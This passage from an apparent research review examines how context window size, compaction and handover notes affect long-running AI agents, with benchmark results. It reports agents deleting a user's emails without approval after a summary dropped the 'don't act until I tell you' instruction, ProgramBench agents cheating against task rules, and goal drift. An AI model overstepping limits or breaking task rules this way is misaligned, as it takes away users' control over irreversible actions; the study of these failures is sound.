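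Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by defining long horizon as a property of the task rather than of the model or the harness. But they also report that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete. A task with 400 dependent moves is long under their definition, but that doesn't show whether an agent that completes it succeeded because of the model or because of the software that kept track of the board.

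## Whether a smaller context window makes an agent lose coherence sooner

A job with a 100,000-token trace fills half of a 200,000-token window, but its trace is 6.25 times as long as a 16,000-token window (T/W = 6.25, the ratio of trace to window). If a job counts as long-horizon when its trace exceeds the window, a smaller window can make an ordinary job long-horizon, and the agent should have more trouble staying coherent. But a smaller window doesn't change the minimum number of actions the job requires, H*, or the hours a person would need to do it. If length is measured in either of those ways, the agent should do about as well as before, as long as its harness carries forward what later steps need.

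### Six benchmarks in small windows

Belcak and colleagues tested whether a smaller context window makes an agent lose coherence sooner, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They were mainly interested in cost, because a model needs more time and memory to generate each token when its context is long. On the same hardware, three models with downloadable weights cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

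In the baseline runs, the harness appended everything to the context. In the others, it limited the context and set a lower threshold for compaction, such as 12,000 tokens for a 16,000-token limit. Once the context passed the threshold, the harness told the model to stop work and write a handover covering the objective, established facts, changes and checks so far, failed approaches and the remaining plan. It then cleared the context, left the agent's files unchanged, and restarted the agent with the original task and the handover.

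The largest limit was 48,000 tokens. The table compares the full history with the smallest limit on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest limit | Opus 4.5: full history / smallest limit | GPT-5.6 Sol: full history / smallest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real programs) | 500 | 16,000 | 70.0% / 68.8% | 84.4% / 84.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (the same in nine programming languages) | 300 | 16,000 | 66.3% / 64.3% | 79.3% / 77.7% |
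| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89 | 16,000 | 47.2% / 48.3% | 87.6% / 85.4% |
| FRAMES (questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles) | 824 | 16,000 | 81.0% / 79.6% | 90.2% / 87.1% |
| BFCLv3 (using tools over several turns) | 200 | 12,000 | 62.0% / 62.5% | 39.5% / 39.5% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 184 | 8,000 | 79.3% / 78.8% | 73.9% / 73.9% |

At the smallest limits, Opus 4.5 lost 0.6 percentage points on average and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1. Across all 22 combinations of benchmark and limit, the changes ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and from −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.5 lost more than two points in one combination and GPT-5.6 Sol in five.

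Many of these changes are probably due to chance. One Terminal-Bench task is worth 1.1 points, so Opus 4.5's largest gain came from five tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's largest gain was on SWE-bench Verified with a 48,000-token limit. The harness compacted the context only 0.4 times per task on average in that setting, so at least 60% of the tasks ran without any compaction.

FRAMES is the exception, with both models doing worse on it at every limit. Each answer combines facts from 2 to 15 articles, so a detail that seems irrelevant when the model writes its handover may matter a few articles later.

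### One action per context

Belcak and colleagues also tried an extreme version in which the agent takes a single action before the harness clears the context. If s is a written description of the current state, a the action and r its result, each step is:

a(t) = f(task, s(t))

s(t+1) = update(s(t), a(t), r(t))

The model chooses the action and rewrites the description. It sees its earlier commands and their results only if it has written them down. InfiAgent, by comparison, gives the model its last ten actions.

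| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, one action per context | Median largest context, full history | Median largest context, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 51.8% | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% | 18,000 | 7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 84.3% | 17,000 | 8,000 |

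GPT-5.6 Sol's loss on Terminal-Bench was three tasks. These results contrast with those of Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, whose agents did much worse after a fixed rule deleted their old tool results, reasoning and commands. The studies used different models and different methods of removing context. In the single-action runs, the model chose what to keep while the latest result was still in its context. Belcak and colleagues propose training models to work this way by default.

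### What the savings assume

They estimate that small windows would make the six benchmarks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper for Opus 4.5 and 2.4 to 5.0 times cheaper for GPT-5.6 Sol. At September 2026 prices, the savings were much smaller or absent. With Opus 4.5, running all the SWE-bench Verified tasks cost $420 with the complete history and $313 with a 16,000-token limit. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same limit raised the cost from $168 to $203, largely because the model generated 5.3 million tokens instead of 3.1 million.

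The larger savings depend on providers charging less for short contexts. For a window W and a reference window Wmax, Belcak and colleagues assume that:

price(W) / standard price = 0.2 + 0.8 × (W − 16,000) / (Wmax − 16,000)

For Opus 4.5, with a reference window of 200,000 tokens, a 48,000-token window would cost about 34% of the standard price per token. A 16,000-token window would cost about 20%, which would reduce the $313 to $63. The 20% is an average from the three models with downloadable weights, and the cost of serving Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may fall by a different amount.

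### How long the tasks were to begin with

With the full history, the median run on the two benchmarks in the last table used only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of these tasks would have fit in the models' ordinary windows several times over. Opus 4.5's median run on SWE-bench Verified had a T/W of 0.16 with its 200,000-token window and 2 with the 16,000-token limit. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the ratio at that limit was only 1.1.

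At the 16,000-token limit, the median SWE-bench Verified task involved one handover for Opus 4.5 and two for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few runs needed many more, including one GPT-5.6 Sol run with 61. But the published tables give a single accuracy for each benchmark, so they don't show whether the longest runs succeeded. The single-action runs are a harder test because they put a handover after every step, although the tasks were the same length. By comparison, Anthropic's compiler project took roughly 2,000 sessions.

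Still, the experiment made ordinary tasks long relative to the window without changing the tasks, and accuracy barely changed. This counts against using T/W as a measure of difficulty, at least for ratios of one or two. It is compatible with the weaker claim that outgrowing the window changes what the harness has to do. These agents succeeded because the harness stopped them in time, had them write a handover and restarted them with the original task. Without those steps, an agent limited to 16,000 tokens would have run out of room halfway through a typical Opus 4.5 task.

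*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tests three frontier models on longer tasks, from PaperBench, ProgramBench and PostTrainBench. All three run in the same harness, and the threshold at which it compacts the context is varied. The threshold had no measurable effect on the two models with million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the smallest window of the three, did worse at lower thresholds on PaperBench and PostTrainBench, though the effect on PostTrainBench was less clear.

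Belcak and colleagues attribute the generally good results to two features of the benchmarks. The goal never changes and the agent's progress stays on disk, so the agent can recover most of what compaction discards. SWE-bench has both features, since a half-finished repair stays in the program's files after the context is gone and the harness supplies the original task again each time. The researchers acknowledge that compaction must eventually fail on some tasks, such as recalling any one of a long series of coin tosses, and don't claim to have ruled out tasks that benefit from long context.

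A very high T/W can also be harmless. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov (2026) kept one agent session going through 89 consecutive tasks and 80 million tokens. His harness removed old material by rule, starting with actions whose effects were already saved outside the context. The agent did as well as agents that had a separate session for each task, so the tasks can't have depended much on one another. Like the 5,000 product descriptions, they make a very long trace in which nothing important lies far back.

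### Models that do badly in small windows

Belcak and colleagues repeated the test on SWE-bench Verified with five models that people can download and run themselves, in compressed versions.

| Model | Accuracy, full history | Change at 48,000 tokens (points) | Change at 32,000 tokens (points) | Change at 16,000 tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6% | +0.8 | −0.4 | −3.6 |
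| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.6% | +0.4 | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2% | −0.2 | +0.6 | −7.2 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 70.0% | −3.2 | −5.4 | −13.4 |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0% | −3.8 | −12.6 | −49.4 |

All five lost accuracy at 16,000 tokens, and Qwen 3 Coder Next collapsed to 3.6%. Belcak and colleagues blame mostly its wordiness, which left too little room for useful work between handovers. The number of steps an agent can take in each context is roughly:

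steps per context = (compaction threshold − instructions, task and handover) / tokens per step

Suppose an agent hands over when its context reaches 12,000 tokens, and the instructions, task and previous handover take up 5,000. An agent that uses 500 tokens per step can take 14 steps before the next handover, but one that uses 3,500 can take only two, and may use both to reread the files it was working on. The minimum useful window therefore depends on the size of an agent's steps as well as on the task. On Terminal-Bench, the same model scored 30.3% at 16,000 tokens and 29.2% with the full history.

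Training can also prepare a model for small windows. *RECAP* (2026) presents a method for training agents with compaction and tests them on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions. Each agent had a total budget of 128,000 tokens, which the harness divided into eight contexts of 16,000, four of 32,000, two of 64,000 or one of 128,000. The agent trained with the new method stayed 60% to 63% accurate with contexts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. An agent trained without compaction in a 128,000-token window did well with the full window but considerably worse with short ones.

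The fixed token budget makes this comparison cleaner than most, because agents with small windows couldn't compensate by using more tokens. If anything, they had less room for new work, since every handover used part of the budget.

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air both to do tasks and to write the summaries used in compaction. The trained model solved 66.4% of SWE-bench Verified, 6.6 percentage points more than the original model with the same kind of compaction. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was 4.9 points. GLM-5.2's training also uses this method. How much a small window hurts therefore depends partly on how the model was trained. If accuracy drops when the window shrinks, the cause may be only that the model wasn't trained for those conditions.

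### Context rot

A smaller window may even help an agent stay coherent. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 offered a window of a million tokens, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o, and many people hoped that developers could put everything into the context and let the model work out what was relevant. Breunig recalls that this created new problems. A model may rely too heavily on a long context and neglect what it learned in training, or irrelevant or contradictory material may distort its answers. The general decline in performance as a context fills is known as context rot.

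Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is an early systematic study of the problem. Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. In one experiment, its researchers hid a sentence about a classmate's writing advice in a collection of essays and asked the model what the advice was. They then added more irrelevant text while keeping the question and the hidden sentence the same. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence had less similar wording. Adding one misleading sentence, such as advice from a professor instead of the classmate, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

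Those models are now old, and finding one sentence in a single call is very different from working as an agent. Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested agents in *LOCA-bench*. In one of their 15 tasks, the agent must collect the dates of final exams from a course website and emails, and enter them in a spreadsheet. Zeng and colleagues kept the instructions the same and added courses, announcements and emails until reading everything would take 256,000 tokens instead of 8,000.

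| Tokens needed to read everything | Claude Opus 4.5 (200,000-token window) | GPT-5.2 (400,000) | Gemini 3 Flash (1,050,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| 32,000 | 84.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 64,000 | 65.3% | 52.0% | 36.0% |
| 128,000 | 34.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| 256,000 | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Opus 4.5 fell furthest, partly because its runs outgrew its context window. At the 128,000-token level, its average run was 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, so the harness dropped the oldest text and the agent had to fetch it again. GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash's 101,000, well within their windows, so overflow can't be the main cause of their declines.

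Some of the mistakes look like failures to use information in the context. One agent read that a machine's vibration was 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Another looked at the first 100 products in a shop, found none that matched and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. For most models, runs stopped getting longer once the material to read reached about 96,000 tokens, which suggests that the agents left more and more of it unread.

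But the work also grew, because more courses mean more exams to find and copy. Errors compound over a longer list, so success would fall even if context length had no effect. Chroma had warned about this problem in other benchmarks, which is why its researchers added only irrelevant text. The results from *LOCA-bench* are closer to real work than Chroma's, but they overstate the effect of length alone.

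Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, ran three newer models, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.7-Plus, on the same tasks, and success again generally fell as the material grew. It fell more gradually when the harness compressed the history than when it kept everything. Over all lengths combined, compression raised Kimi-K3's success rate from 69.7% to 70.9% and Qwen3.7-Plus's from 43.6% to 49.9%. Another method, which shortened old text according to its predicted relevance, lowered all three models' success rates by at least 24 points. A shorter context therefore helps only if the harness leaves out the right material.

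The method Luo and colleagues propose held up best. The agent maintains a structured description of the current situation, what it still has to find out and what it still has to do. A separate process checks each change against the evidence. Success stayed broadly stable between 96,000 and 256,000 tokens, and at 256,000 it was 11 to 16 points above the best alternative. The description is close to the single, developing picture of the task that coherence requires, and the checking may matter as much as the shorter context. In another of their benchmarks, the method used five times as many tokens as keeping the full history.

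Belcak and colleagues also report gains, some of them large, from storing long documents as files that the agent could search instead of pasting them into the prompt. On AA-LCR, a set of questions about documents of around 100,000 tokens, Opus 4.5 rose from 65% to 84% with a 16,000-token context limit, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 82% to 83%. These comparisons change more than context length, because the agent can also search, check and reason over many calls. On LOONG, another document benchmark, Opus 4.5 generated about 190 tokens per question when it received the full text and more than 3,000 when it worked as an agent with a 48,000-token limit.

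Context rot may also help explain the nearly flat results on the six long-task benchmarks. A shorter context may help the model use the information it contains, while the handovers may lose information it needs, and the two effects may roughly cancel. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems compact their context well before the window is full to avoid context rot. An agent with a million-token window may therefore never fill more than a fraction of it.

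### Long-context training and agent performance

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, found that training a model to read long contexts better also improved its performance as an agent, which suggests that long contexts matter to agents. They put together about 14,000 exercises in finding, combining and reasoning about information in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. After further training on these exercises, a model already trained as an agent gained 4.8 points on GAIA and 7.0 on BrowseComp, two tests that require searching the web.

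The exercises involved no actions, so the model must have learned something from reading that carried over to agent work. That may have been better reasoning rather than longer attention, because nearly a fifth of the exercises were difficult mathematics problems with their conditions scattered through a long text. Practice in reasoning could help an agent with a context of any length.

In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied long-context skills separately. They converted records of agents' work into three kinds of exercise and trained a version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each. In the first, the model has to find a particular passage among similar ones, and in the second it has to combine evidence from several places. In the third, state tracking, it has to work out what a file contained after a series of edits, which resembles what a programming agent has to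 keep track of during a long job. All versions then received the same final training as agents.

| Exercises | Repairing programs (SWE-bench Verified) | Hard web searches (BrowseComp) | Operating websites (WebArena) | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 12.5% | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Finding passages | 50.9% | 13.1% | 30.3% | 9.3% |
| Combining evidence | 52.1% | 13.9% | 29.9% | 6.9% |
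| State tracking | 53.1% | 12.7% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Each kind of exercise gave the best results on a different sort of work, so handling long contexts probably isn't a single skill that a model with a larger window either has or lacks. But the differences between the exercises are mostly small, and much of the improvement came from the agent records used to make them. The model reached 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified when Peng and colleagues trained it on the unconverted records, and 54.4% when they trained it on a mixture of all three exercises.

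Peng and colleagues also measured which skills improved together before the final training. Gains in tracing connections through a large network correlated at 0.8 with gains in summarising code and in fixing bugs, but this rests on only five versions of one model. With so few, two unrelated rankings would correlate at 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen, and they compared many pairs of skills. The pattern is plausible, since tracing connections and working with code both involve following dependencies, but the evidence is weak.

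### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies varies the window separately from how far back an agent has to remember. *RECAP* comes closest, running the same tasks at several window sizes with a fixed budget of 128,000 tokens, but that budget is small by current standards. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes successful runs on 200 tasks, compacts their contexts partway through and tests whether the agent can still finish. Because the agent starts from a point at which success was possible, a failure is easier to trace to the compaction. The comparison also needs runs that continue from the same point with the full context, since some of the original successes will have been lucky.

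A decisive experiment could use programming projects with traces of about a million tokens, each in two versions. In one version, twenty decisions from the beginning matter again near the end. These should be decisions the finished code doesn't reveal, such as banning a library because of its licence. In the other version, the harness repeats each decision just before the agent needs it. Researchers would run both versions with windows of 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million tokens, using the same model and total budget. They would count how often the agent contradicts an earlier decision and how often it finishes the project.

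If the agent does worse in small windows only when it has to remember the decisions itself, small windows make it lose coherence sooner because information is lost. If it does equally badly in small windows with and without reminders, the cause is the restarts or the lack of room to work. If the agent with reminders does better in small windows, context rot was hurting its performance in the large ones. If window size makes no difference in either version, it has little to do with how long an agent stays coherent. Running the experiment on models with and without training in compaction would show whether such training can remove any loss.

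Testing whether a smaller context window makes an agent lose coherence sooner would take far more runs than most current benchmarks provide. To detect a drop from 50% to 45% reliably, researchers need about 1,600 independent runs for each window size and version, or somewhat fewer if they compare results on the same projects.

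## What is lost when work is handed over through notes and summaries

The agents that stayed accurate in small context windows could reread their own files, and the harness gave them the original task again after every handover. Information that exists only in the context is harder to carry over. Belcak and colleagues show why with an imaginary tool that tosses a coin and reports each result. If summaries have a maximum length, an agent that keeps tossing will eventually lose some results and can only guess when asked for one of them.

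The limit follows from counting. A series of n tosses can turn out in 2ⁿ ways. If a model has a vocabulary of V different tokens, it can write V^k different summaries of k tokens. To give every possible series its own summary, it needs:

2ⁿ ≤ V^k, or n ≤ k × log₂(V)

A 3,000-token summary drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can record at most about 50,000 coin tosses, and only with a perfect code. A model that uses one token per toss can record only 3,000.

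Belcak and colleagues address the problem in their own example with a harness that stores every message and lets the agent search the record. The agent could then look up toss 41,207 without keeping it in context. But it would search only because the question names the toss. If an agent has lost the instruction "ask before deleting anything", a full inbox and a delete command give it no reason to search the record.

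*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a record of this kind. Before each compaction, the harness saved the complete history to a file and put the file's location in the summary. This gave no measurable improvement over ordinary summaries on any of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The test was weak, though, because the agents' own files already contained most of what they needed.

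The coin-toss argument also covers only missing information. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures of context management into information that is missing, degraded, buried or polluted. An agent can therefore go wrong even when the right fact is in its notes.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

Rules about how to work are especially easy to lose. In the ProgramBench benchmark, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The instructions forbid copying the original, using the internet, and submitting a program derived from or wrapped around the original. These rules appear only in the first message, so after a compaction the agent has them only if the summary includes them.

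Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Across the models, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Part of this rise could be due to differences between the runs that reach a thirtieth compaction and those that end earlier. But losses also accumulate, because the model writes each summary from the previous one and nothing restores a rule once it is left out.

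The agents in these runs began cheating before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules doesn't explain why they cheated. An agent that is already breaking a rule may instead have little reason to include that rule in its summary.

The same paper examined 44 recorded programming sessions with real users. One language model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and another checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries omitted 19% of the instructions overall. They omitted 6.2% of instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer a requested feature from the half-built program, but it can't tell from the code that the user wanted to approve each change first. The analysis didn't measure whether the agents went on to break the missing instructions.

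*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent still followed an instruction after its context was compacted. The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to." After 100,000 tokens the harness compacted the context, and the user sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before the compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

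The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent broke it in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). In a separate condition, the user repeated the instruction immediately after the compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, which may be why a reminder isn't always enough.

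In their larger test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted 15 such instructions into long conversations, tool-using sessions and research runs. The summaries kept 17% of them on average, far below the 81% in the recorded programming sessions. The conditions were harsher, since the instruction usually appeared once, at the start of 100,000 tokens of largely unrelated text, and the models writing the summaries were mostly small or older. Retention was much higher in shorter contexts, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in the tool-using sessions. Adding "This is an important constraint" helped less, raising retention from 9% to 22% with one model and prompt.

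A separate list worked much better. A small model read only the user's messages and copied any lasting instruction into the list, which the harness attached to every summary. Retention rose above 90% in all three settings. When models then had to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it, the share choosing correctly rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. The improvement didn't require a larger context window or a better summariser, so limited space doesn't make these losses unavoidable. A ten-word instruction takes up very little of a 3,000-token summary, but a model summarising for the next step tends to leave it out.

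### Losing the place in a task

A summary can contain the right facts and still disrupt the agent's next actions. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks through simulated apps. The apps keep their data, so the agent can look up almost anything it has forgotten. With MiniMax-M3 as both agent and summariser and a limit of 4,096 tokens, success on 168 tasks fell from 85.7% with the full history to 71.4% with a widely used summary prompt.

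Reliability fell further than ability. The share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of two runs dropped by 10.7 percentage points, from 94.0% to 83.3%. The share it solved in both runs dropped by 17.9 points, from 77.4% to 59.5%.

To find out what had changed, Min and colleagues restarted the agent from each point where compaction had occurred, with the apps in the same state, both with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to produce an error. The agent also repeated more of its earlier tool calls, apparently to recover information it had already found.

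The researchers also looked at the last decision before the end of a task. With contexts of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when the harness had dropped the oldest text and kept the latest exchanges word for word. A summary turns an ordered series of actions into a description of progress and plans, which makes it harder for the agent to tell that the work is finished. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from the effects of omitted facts or poor use of the facts that remain.

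Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm done by individual compactions in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*. For each of 197 compactions, they ran nine continuations with the summary and nine without it. The summary lengthened the remaining work in 151 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12. Eleven summaries lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

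If h is the drop in the chance of success that one compaction causes when no others follow it, the total loss is:

success with full history − success with compaction = average of (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The sum covers all m compactions in a run, so if each loses one percentage point on average, thirty lose thirty points. A method that looks harmless in tests with one or two handovers could do serious damage on a project with hundreds. The average would also hide a rare compaction that caused most of the loss.

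Better instructions to the summariser recovered much of what AppWorld agents had lost. In the earlier study, Min and colleagues compared summaries that led to few blocked or repeated actions with summaries that led to many, and had a model revise the summariser's prompt based on the differences. The success rate rose from 71.4% to 77.1% with MiniMax-M3 and from 46.1% to 84.5% with Kimi-K2.7-Code, slightly above the 82.7% that Kimi-K2.7-Code achieved with its full history.

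Belcak and colleagues reached a similar view on what a summary should contain. Ordinary summaries tend to weight every fact equally and overemphasise whatever recurs in the trace. The summaries that best preserved accuracy were closer to a brief for the next worker, with a nearly word-for-word copy of the task, what the agent was doing and intended to do next, a plan, and a list of conditions for calling the work complete. When a person gives feedback along the way, even a good brief is more likely to fall short, because it also has to cover what that person may ask for later.

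### Notes that are out of date

An agent's notes can become wrong when the world changes, so keeping more of them isn't always safer. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that chooses a tool for each task and remembers which tools worked. Partway through, a hidden rule changed and the remembered tools began to fail. From then on, an agent that kept every memory active succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. An agent that withdrew a memory after repeated contradictions succeeded 95.0% of the time and made most of its errors in the first few tasks after the change.

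| Simulated setting, after earlier facts had reversed | Every memory kept active | No memory | Contradicted memories withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Choosing a tool for real files | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| Following a user's preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |

These figures cover only the phase after earlier facts had reversed. Keeping everything worked well while conditions were stable. The agent was also a fixed program rather than a language model, so it couldn't detect that a memory looked old or try something else on a guess.

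The reasoning behind the result applies more widely. If an agent retrieves an outdated note with probability r and follows it with probability f, and its current notes raise its success rate by b, memory does more harm than good when:

r × f > b

If an agent retrieves an outdated note in 60% of tasks and follows it half the time, its current notes have to add more than 30 percentage points to its success rate to make up for the mistakes.

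Tests suggest that language models often fail to pick out the current fact. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model answered 19 of 100 questions correctly without any memory, 37 with the full memory, and 97 when given only the statement that was still true. The prompts differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *MoM* (2026) reports that the problem grows with the length of the history. HippoRAG-v2, an established retrieval system, correctly answered 69% of simple questions about changed facts with a history of 6,000 tokens, but 39% with 262,000. On the two longest histories tested, it returned an outdated fact 22% to 36% of the time.

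Replacing an old fact when a new one arrives works well if the harness can tell that both concern the same thing. On a test of this kind, Zhou and colleagues raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.0% by keeping the latest value. "The meeting is in Room A" plainly conflicts with "the meeting is in Room B", but the conflict is harder to spot between a note about running tests and the announcement of a new build system, which may not mention tests.

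### Notes that are accurate but useless

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests whether agents write notes that help them later. In each puzzle, the agent must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid of coloured squares. Each of 25 puzzles appears eight times over a run of 200, usually after long gaps, with the same rule but a different grid. The agent can therefore reuse the rule but not an old answer.

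Each example the agent requests costs one point, as does each wrong answer, and an unsolved puzzle costs 16. To measure what an agent has learned, Lenton and colleagues compare its costs with those of the same agent without any memory:

share learned = (cost without memory − cost with memory) / (cost without memory − cost with perfect memory)

An agent with perfect memory would need the usual effort the first time a puzzle appeared and none after that. The denominator is the learnable budget, which is the most effort that any memory could save.

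GPT-6 Luna ran in three available harnesses, prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw. Its instructions explained that the puzzles would return and that every example carried a one-point penalty. With the harnesses' normal prompts, the information it chose to keep barely reduced its penalties. In prime-agent, it never marked a note for use in later sessions. In openclaw, no memory reached long-term storage. Hermes-agent loaded its stored skills whenever a puzzle returned, but these contained general advice that didn't reduce the penalties.

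*Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent called Foma, reports that in the hermes-agent runs, the model solved 52% of returning puzzles when something in memory named the puzzle and 81% when nothing did. The notes may have misled the model, but it may also have written more about the puzzles it found hardest.

Lenton and colleagues then told the agents to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, and save it to run the next time. With the same model and harnesses, this saved 0.17 to 0.62 of the learnable budget, according to Foma. The same approach cut costs by 62% to 72% on fresh grids for the same puzzles after the run.

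The instruction contained the most important insight, that a short program could capture each rule and be tested on the examples. Only someone who already knew this about the work could have given that instruction. The result therefore shows that the storage worked, and that the model didn't find a useful form for its notes under the harnesses' own prompts. Puzzles with exact rules are also unusually well suited to programs.

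The results for other models depend heavily on which model writes the notes and which one uses them. GLM-5.3 Flash is the stronger of the two models in the table.

| What the agent carried forward | Cost saved on puzzles it had met | Cost saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash: stored examples only | 44% | None measurable |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: checked programs, as instructed | 74% | None measurable |
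| Qwen3.5-9B: the same instructions | None measurable | None measurable |
| Qwen3.5-9B: programs and notes written by GLM, as instructed | 34% | None measurable |
| Qwen3.5-9B: weights trained on GLM's moves | 57% | 29% |

No form of notes made an agent measurably better at puzzles it hadn't seen, even though all the rules draw on the same basic operations. Training the weights did improve performance on unseen puzzles, although part of that gain came from learning to use the harness. On this evidence, notes can help an agent reuse a particular solution but do little to make it better at the work. The models were relatively small and the puzzles were from the easiest of the benchmark's three levels, so stronger models might do better.

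### Facts that don't reach the agent in time

Without special instructions, GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle in prime-agent. But the harness displayed only six stored entries at a time and selected them before the next puzzle was known. Although the rules were still in storage, the right one reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns.

In a July 2026 experiment, a second agent followed the main agent's recent trace, kept an organised store of requirements, facts and earlier attempts, and decided when to insert a reminder. The main agent therefore didn't have to know when to search its notes. The share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose by 8.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 6.8 on τ²-bench. Selective reminders worked better than constant reminders or showing the main agent the whole store.

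### Gradual changes of goal

An agent may also keep its notes but slowly stop pursuing its original goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on its code to study how pressure from the context can undermine a goal. The later paper also cites Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of running a vending machine, as evidence that even capable models could fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Such failures show a loss of coherence but not necessarily a changed goal, since a long run can go wrong for many other reasons.

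Handovers can change a goal much more abruptly. When the summary in the inbox experiment changed "suggest deletions" to "delete promotional emails and spam", comparing the agent's later actions with its notes wouldn't have revealed a problem, because every deletion matched the incorrect goal in the notes. The agent would have needed the user's original words to notice the mistake, which is a good reason for the harness to supply them unchanged after every handover.

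### Why code and tests survive better than prose

A fixed goal and progress saved in files helped agents work in small context windows, and handovers are even safer when a mistake produces a visible failure. A test gives the same result whether or not the agent remembers writing it. But a note such as "login works" may have been wrong when it was written or become wrong since, and the agent can't tell by rereading it.

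GPT-5.3-Codex's results also suggest that saved files help. When the harness compacted the model's context at 160,000 tokens instead of 260,000, the model's score for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. Its score for rebuilding programs, where files contain nearly all of the agent's progress, stayed roughly the same. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* also cites a task at the opposite extreme, OOLONG-Pairs, whose answer depends on almost every line of a long input. An agent built on GPT-5 that relied on compaction scored 0.1 on that task, but 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents contain the answer.

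Handover is riskier when later steps depend on a user's changing instructions, on the reasons for rejecting an option, or on facts that may have changed. Some of this information can be built into software checks. If a project bans libraries with a certain licence, a test can reject any version of the program that includes one. A harness can also require the user's approval before it runs a delete command, so the rule holds even if every summary omits it.

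Prose notes are more reliable when the agent can check them against a record it didn't write from memory. Foma retells an example from Anthropic in which Claude, playing Pokémon, had noted the wrong location for a building beside a mountain. It relied on the note, went the wrong way and dropped over a ledge it couldn't climb back up. A later process compared the note with the session's transcript and corrected it, and Claude then found its way through the mountain to the next city. This only works for facts in the record, and the record may not include the reason for rejecting a design.

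## Whether long coherence comes from the model or the harness

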